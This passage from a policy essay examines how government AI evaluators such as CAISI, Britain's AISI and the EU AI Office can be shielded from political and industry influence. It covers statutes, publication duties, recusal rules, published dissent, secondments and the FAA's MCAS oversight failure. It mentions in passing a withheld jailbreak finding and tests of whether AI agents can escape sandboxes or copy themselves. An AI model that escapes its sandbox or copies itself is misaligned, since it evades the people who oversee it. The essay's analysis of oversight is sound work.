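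Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director of CAISI. At his confirmation hearing in March, he had promised to deliver the administration's AI Action Plan and "enable an era of maximum American innovation" (Zhang, 2026, *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*). Nominees usually endorse the president's programme, so this promise is weak evidence of how Raman would treat a politically awkward finding. But he has to run CAISI while also running NIST, a much larger agency. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there still wasn't one in November.

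The testing framework required by the June order was ready by early August. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

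The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the secret framework and the export controls together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The government's treatment of Anthropic gives other labs a strong reason to volunteer, but several had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so fear cannot be the only reason they cooperate. The secrecy matters more for evaluators, because nobody outside the system can check whether the government holds labs it likes and labs it dislikes to the same standard.

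In November the Associated Press (AP) reported that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who knew about the discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group led by four officials that has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

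Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions about cyber security and biological weapons, and that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The informality adds to the problem because there may be no record if an official asks for a change to a report. A formal transfer would at least produce a document stating who can give the centre instructions and about what.

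ABC News reports that others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has merit, because CAISI's distance from the White House in June did not protect its work. It left the centre out of the executive order and with only a minor role in the decision about Anthropic. AISI's experience also supports the argument somewhat. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute has far more money and apparently more influence across government than CAISI. But AISI has kept publishing. An evaluator close to power can influence decisions while outsiders check its work, as long as it reports publicly. If it reports only to the White House, it depends on officials there to want accurate answers.

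### Legal protection compared

CAISI's position changed so easily in 2026 partly because no statute established it. Lutnick had reshaped the old AI Safety Institute in much the same way in 2025, at the president's direction (NIST, 2025) and without needing a vote in Congress. Legal protection varies considerably among the other public bodies.

| | Legal basis | Who appoints the head | Who decides on publication |
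|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA and EMA | Their own EU regulations | The agency's board, from candidates the Commission proposes | The law requires them to publish their assessments |
| AI Office | A Commission decision; the AI Act gives its powers to the Commission | The Commission | Mainly the Commission |
| AISI | None of its own; part of a ministry | The ministry | The ministry |
| CAISI | None of its own; part of NIST | The Commerce Department | The administration |

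EFSA and EMA have the strongest protection. National governments nominate most of their board members, so politicians still have some influence, but no single minister can replace the director or stop a report. If the Commission departs from EMA's opinion on a medicine, it must attach a detailed explanation. A similar rule in America would have required the Commerce Department to set out CAISI's findings on Fable and explain why it was departing from them.

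These laws have not kept politics out entirely. The Commission reappointed the EMA committee member whose interests the agency had found disqualifying. In December 2020 Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, publicly pressed EMA to approve the BioNTech-Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine before Christmas. EMA brought its committee's meeting forward from 29 to 21 December, explaining that the company had supplied the remaining data. That may fully explain the change. Even if political pressure also played a part, outsiders could read EMA's published assessment and judge whether the evidence supported approval.

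EFSA's founding regulation did not protect it from industry either, although it required independence. Bánáti chaired the agency's board while she held a post at ILSI, and Renckens left for Syngenta without a proper check. Statutory protection mainly stops ministers from interfering, so an agency still needs separate rules on its experts' interests and its staff's later jobs.

AISI has no such protection, and ministers have already changed its remit. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, the government announced that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its founding paper had included discrimination among the subjects it should study. Ministers have otherwise treated it well, increasing its funding and letting it publish findings that labs would rather not see. But its freedom to publish depends on their goodwill, because a minister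 could order it to stop without asking Parliament.

The AI Office is harder to abolish than AISI, since EU law obliges the Commission to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its permanent officials have secure jobs, and labs can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. But the office does not have its own board, and the commissioner responsible for it, Henna Virkkunen, is also in charge of strengthening Europe's technology industry. If she opposed a fine because it might deter investment, the office's staff could not impose it themselves. The Scientific Panel is a partial safeguard, because its members can send a formal alert about a dangerous model without the Commission's permission. No public case has tested whether the office would act against the Commission's industrial aims.

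### Bills to protect CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would establish CAISI in law and authorise up to $20 million for it. The House Science Committee debated and amended the bill in the last week of June, and there were no reports of further progress by early December. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI needs more powers, and whether it should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department.

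The draft Great American AI Act, which would have CAISI license outside auditors, would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The draft's provision to override state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats, which left the bill little chance of passing in the current Congress. Any bill that has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

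Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State. Commerce's main mission is economic growth, which could conflict with a warning that delays a profitable model. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security expertise that CAISI could use. But after any of these moves, CAISI would still answer to a cabinet secretary. The War Department would be an especially awkward choice, because its head has declared one of the labs CAISI tests a supply chain risk.

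An older proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would expand CAISI into "CAISI+" and make its director, by law, the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review CAISI+ after three years, and the National Academies would study the quality of its science. CAISI+ would also report to Congress every year. The proposal would offer the influence that supporters of the White House arrangement want, with outside checks that the informal version lacks.

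Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate CAISI from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. A statute would make abolition harder, but one that only confirmed CAISI's existence and present tasks would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The Commerce Department could still have replaced Burns, and Cairncross could still have stopped the reports.

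A duty to publish would help more. The law could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release. Officials could remove details that would help an attacker, but would have to send the full report to the relevant committees of Congress and explain what they removed and why. Under that rule, the administration could have kept the Fable jailbreak secret but not CAISI's overall judgement of the safeguards.

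A fixed term for the director might also discourage dismissals, though recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for Congress to stop a president from removing agency heads. The duty to publish would be more durable, because it would bind whoever held the post.

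## Keeping technical competence without handing over judgement

A duty to publish is useful only if the evaluator's staff are skilled enough to find something worth publishing. Evaluators compete for those staff with the labs they test, which can pay many times more.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its job advert, *Expression of Interest*. The New York Times reports that only senior leaders earn more and that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join. An engineer who left a lab job paying $2 million a year for AISI's top technical salary, about $195,000, would earn about $5.4 million less over a three-year "tour of duty".

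Paying even £145,000 within the civil service requires a workaround. AISI pays its top technical grade a base salary of £74,605 plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base salary, so it is about £21,600 a year instead of the £42,000 it would be on the full amount. AISI says its technical team has nonetheless grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100.

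NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 advert for a research scientist at CAISI, gave a salary range of $120,579 to $195,200, so the two institutes' salary ceilings are almost identical. CAISI is at a disadvantage because the post was open only to US citizens, while AISI can consider applicants of any nationality, and because CAISI has money for far fewer people. In its May 2026 costing of CAISI's work, the think tank IFP put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 people if it spent nothing on computing.

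IFP thinks CAISI will need to pay its senior researchers more than the ordinary federal scale allows. Special pay authorities make this possible only up to a point. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even a median AI specialist.

The AI Office has 38 people working on AI safety, the fewest of the three relative to its legal duties. It has hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents, whose basic pay in its first recruitment round in 2024 started at roughly 4,000 euros a month before allowances. The Commission can generally keep contract agents for no more than six years, so even those who want to stay may have to leave.

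Low pay also affects which lab employees can afford to join. Someone with valuable shares in her former lab can live on a government salary more easily than a colleague with a mortgage and no shares, so an evaluation body that pays badly may attract the recruits with the largest conflicts of interest. But people who turn down millions probably care a good deal about the work, and conflict-of-interest rules can't create that commitment.

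IFP suggests that Congress create a foundation through which industry and charities could pay for fellowships and other projects at NIST, including at CAISI. Money from charities might help, but lab-funded fellowships would make the evaluator's staff depend on the companies they test.

### What each recusal rule costs

A hypothetical institute has 100 technical staff, 40 of whom came from four labs, ten from each. Half of each group left their lab within the past two years. Four of the eight people on the biology team came recently from lab A, and the other four have never worked at a lab. The institute is about to test lab A's new model.

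| Rule | Removed from the institute's 100 | Removed from the biology team's eight |
|---|---|---|
| No work on a former lab's models for two years | 5 | 4 |
| No work on any lab's models for two years after leaving one | 20 | 4 |
| No work on any lab's models, ever, after working at one | 40 | 4 |

Under same-lab recusal, the institute loses only five people from this evaluation, and they can still test the other three labs' models. A permanent bar takes all 40 former lab employees off every evaluation.

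The biology team loses half its eight members under any of the rules, because four of lab A's five recent leavers are on it. Former colleagues tend to follow one another, so averages hide this kind of loss. If only two of the eight biologists know how to run a particular test, and any two are equally likely to be the ones who do, recusal has a 21 percent chance of removing both and a 79 percent chance of removing at least one. If the two specialists were instead drawn at random from all 100 staff, the chance of losing both would be about 0.2 percent.

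The rules' effects on the team differ more when it tests another lab's model. Same-lab recusal then removes nobody, while the two broader bars still remove four people. An evaluator could therefore adopt same-lab recusal for everyone and use hiring to keep small teams from losing too many members, for example by letting no lab supply more than a quarter of a team. With two lab A people instead of four, the biology team would keep six members for a test of lab A's model. The evaluator could also borrow a biologist from another institute.

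If two of the five evaluators who recently left each lab still hold shares they cannot sell, they also have an interest in every competitor's results. Testing lab A's model would then mean removing 11 people instead of five, because the six shareholders who came from other labs would be excluded along with the five people who recently left lab A.

Agencies often warn that stricter conflict-of-interest rules will make them lose experts. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports that when it tightened its rules in 2025, only four members of its committees and other groups had an interest incompatible with membership, and all four gave it up to stay. That is encouraging, but EMA had already screened these people under its earlier rules, and an engineer who spent four years at a lab cannot give up that history the way an expert can give up a consultancy.

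### Witnesses without a vote

An evaluator can use the knowledge of an expert with a conflict of interest without giving her a say in the conclusion. The European Food Safety Authority calls these people hearing experts, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) calls them expert witnesses. They present information and answer questions, and the committee members then deliberate without them. EMA's 2025 policy clarified when the agency may use expert witnesses.

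An engineer who left lab A last year could explain how its safeguards fit together and which internal records the evaluator should ask for. The evaluator's own staff would then decide what to test and what the results meant. Her influence would also be easier to trace than that of someone who spent months in a panel's discussions, because her answers as a witness would be in the minutes. According to EFSA's *Trusted science*, when the agency penalises an expert for hiding a conflict of interest, it reviews the opinions the expert contributed to and tries to establish how far the expert influenced them.

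The World Health Organization's cancer agency has a similar role for invited specialists, who may join discussions but may not interpret the cancer data or take part in the final classification. Critics of the agency's 2015 classification of glyphosate objected to the presence of Christopher Portier, an invited specialist who worked part-time for an environmental group, even though he had no vote.

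A witness can also mislead by leaving things out, and a panel without expertise will not know what else to ask. The evaluator could put its questions in writing and ask someone from a rival lab about the same points. The rival's witness has the opposite incentive, so the panel can be more confident if the two agree.

### Dividing testing, interpretation and publication

Former lab employees may be the best people to attack a model but the wrong people to decide whether its weaknesses are serious. An evaluator can give those jobs to different staff. Similarly, in large clinical trials, doctors with ties to the sponsoring company treat the patients, while an independent committee reviews the results as they accumulate and advises whether to stop the trial.

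Publication can also be a separate job. In 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers its figures before release, so they can no longer prepare a response in advance. An evaluator could likewise give one official the final decision on its reports and set the release date before it knows the results.

The interpreters could work from results without the lab's name on them, although they would often recognise a model from its abilities or style. A bigger problem is that they see only what the testers recorded. If a tester thinks a strange answer is unimportant and leaves it out of her notes, nobody later in the process can correct her. Software such as Transect, which AISI has released, can reduce this dependence on the testers' notes by helping evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a test and check their interpretation against the full transcript.

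### Building the tests in-house

An evaluator that writes its own tests does not have to accept a lab's view of which dangers matter. AISI has built simulated company networks, along with tests of whether agents can break out of a sealed-off computing environment and whether models can copy themselves. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations.

Such tests keep their value only if labs do not see them. TIME reported in January 2025 that the labs had agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests on their servers or to make individual testers identify themselves. A lab that doesn't know who ran a damaging test also cannot hold it against the tester when she applies for a job.

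In-house tests are expensive. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards, which is more than its current budget. The estimate may be too low because IFP assumes that many test suites can run for years before they need major updates. AISI's experience suggests that hacking tests need them sooner, since models beat "The Last Ones" in April 2026 and the much harder "Zero Energy" by December.

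Writing the tests in-house doesn't remove a lab's outlook either if everyone who writes them trained at that lab. In November 2024, AISI offered to pay outsiders for new evaluations. A bounty like this can bring in ideas that no former lab employee would have had, but someone on the staff still has to judge which ideas are good.

### A second institute

In April 2024 AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Their joint reports drew on two sets of specialists, and a lab would have found it harder to talk two institutes into softer wording than one. An international network of evaluators now works on common methods, and met in Seoul in July 2026.

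But a joint test is a weaker check than a repeat test, because two teams that plan their work together may make the same mistake. A second institute that starts from the raw task and the same version of the model can find the first one's mistakes. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were useful because they took their own measurements.

Few institutes could do this for the most capable models. A second institute would need access from the same lab, which could refuse, and it would probably have recruited from the same few companies. Governments can also quarrel, or one can stop its institute from publishing, as the US government did in June 2026. Three or four capable institutes would make the arrangement sturdier than two would. Germany, Australia and Japan are candidates because each already cooperates with AISI or has its own institute.

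### Published dissent

EFSA attaches minority opinions to its panels' conclusions. In 2009 two members of its biological hazards panel disagreed in print with their colleagues about the risk from antibiotic resistance genes in genetically modified plants. Readers could see the majority's view, the objection and the names of those who made it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its employees a comparable right. Staff who disagree with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel must review, and can ask the commission to make it public. A model evaluator could add a short statement to a report if any tester thought the summary understated a result. That would make it harder for a director to soften a report quietly, because she would have to persuade her testers first.

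A tester who hopes to work for a lab one day has a reason not to criticize it publicly under their own name. Anonymous dissent would help in an institute of 100 people but do little in a team of eight, where the author would be easy to identify. Testers are also least likely to dissent when they all share an assumption, because they see nothing to object to, even though dissent would be most useful then.

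### Secondments with exit rules

A secondment brings in a specialist for a fixed period, after which she returns to her employer. AISI's job advert mentions secondments, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs. IFP suggests temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets American universities, state governments and some non-profits lend staff to federal agencies. Companies cannot lend staff under the Act, so it would not bring a lab's current employees into CAISI.

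That exclusion is sensible because a lab engineer on loan still depends on the lab for her promotion and often her salary, and she will take what she learns about the evaluator's tests back to the lab. University staff are safer, though a university that tests models for a lab could have some of the same interests.

Hiring people from labs on fixed-term contracts is better than borrowing them from their employers. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, hires programme managers this way, usually for three to five years. Many come from industry, and they resign from their old employers, so nobody is holding a post for them. An evaluator's contract could also require testers not to help any lab pass the evaluator's tests for two years after they leave, though they could still take a job at a lab. A ban on all lab jobs would be simpler to enforce, but few people would accept one without several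 months' pay in return.

### How the FAA lost sight of MCAS

All these designs keep the final judgement with the public body. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, authorises manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work on a new aircraft on its behalf, because it has never had enough staff to check every part itself. For the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing chose, paid and managed the roughly 1,500 employees who did this, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

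The aircraft had a new system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing originally designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. In this form, one faulty sensor could set it off. A faulty sensor reading did so repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

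Official inquiries found that parts of the FAA knew about MCAS, but no one there understood its importance. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including EASA, described how information reached the agency in fragments and went to disconnected groups. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

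The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee was harsher in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Some of the Boeing representatives who were supposed to act for the FAA had raised concerns within the company but not told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found cases, on the MAX and an earlier aircraft, in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

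A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary disagreed about the system as a whole, concluding in January 2020 that American certification was effective. It wanted to improve delegation rather than end it. This view had some merit, because American aviation had become extremely safe under delegation. FAA engineers might also have accepted Boeing's mistaken assumption that pilots would react to a fault within seconds. But they did not know the system's final form, so they could not question Boeing's assumption about it.

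Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the representatives a manufacturer selects, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. An expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised system still left room for retaliation, particularly over pay and the order of layoffs. Such rules can reduce Boeing's power over the representatives but can't remove it as long as Boeing employs them.

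EASA's original approval of the MAX shows a risk of relying on a second institute. EASA had accepted much of the FAA's work under an agreement between the two authorities, so both regulators had approved the aircraft without each examining it in full. After the crashes, EASA did its own review and test flights before it let the MAX return to service in Europe.

AI evaluators could make the FAA's mistake without formally delegating anything. Suppose a lab says in June that its new agent can only read files. The evaluator considers the agent low-risk and relies on the lab's own safety tests. In August the lab lets the agent send emails and run code. It tells the evaluator's cyber team, but the staff who write the assessment never hear about the change, so their report is wrong even though everything the lab said was true.

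Separating testing from interpretation and publication makes this kind of failure more likely because it creates more groups that may not talk to one another. An evaluator that divides the work should make one of its own employees responsible for following each critical system from the first test to the final report. It should also reconsider its decision to rely on the lab's tests whenever that system changes significantly.

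### Lab alumni or a separate public career

One answer to the staffing problem is to hire people from labs and manage their conflicts of interest, as AISI does. AISI has continued to promote these hires. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The best argument for this approach is that much of what an evaluator needs to know is unpublished. A former employee knows which safety tests a lab rushes and which of its records would reveal a problem. A career official might take years to learn this, and by then the lab would have changed its methods. In a large institute, same-lab recusal keeps nearly all this knowledge available. AISI's record of finding serious flaws also supports this approach.

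The opposing view is that government should train and keep its own specialists. The commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for the US government to start rebuilding its expertise now. The government could follow the model of American bank supervisors, who hire many examiners early in their careers and train them for several years before letting them lead an examination.

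Supporters of a public career path can argue that recusal deals with a person's past but does little about their hopes of a future job at a lab. Studies of patent examiners and credit analysts suggest that such hopes can affect decisions. Recusal also fails for people at the top. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, concerns Matt Clifford, who planned to keep chairing ARIA, a British public research funder, after taking a role at Anthropic. Onwurah asked the AI minister whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant to manage through recusal. ARIA does not evaluate models, but the government should plainly consider such a conflict too significant for the chair of a body that does.

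A career path for graduates would be affordable but slow to produce experienced staff. If an evaluator hired 15 graduates a year and a fifth of its trainees left annually, it would have about 50 trainees after the fifth intake. At average pay of £80,000, they would cost roughly £4 million a year, a small part of AISI's budget. But only six would have four years' experience. If labs poached the best trainees, the evaluator would have paid to train the labs' staff.

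The disagreement depends partly on how quickly knowledge of a lab goes out of date. If it is mostly obsolete after two years, a long cooling-off period would remove the reason for hiring former lab employees, and same-lab recusal is the better rule. If the useful part is general skill at finding flaws, it lasts much longer, and an evaluator could wait for people to sever their ties or teach the skill in-house. Nobody seems to have measured this. Recent inside knowledge probably matters most for attacking safeguards and least for deciding what a result means, so an evaluator could begin by training career staff to interpret and publish results while it keeps hiring testers from labs.

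Career staff would also need protection from their own managers. The FAA specialists who objected to Boeing's designs were career officials with the right expertise, but their managers overruled them.
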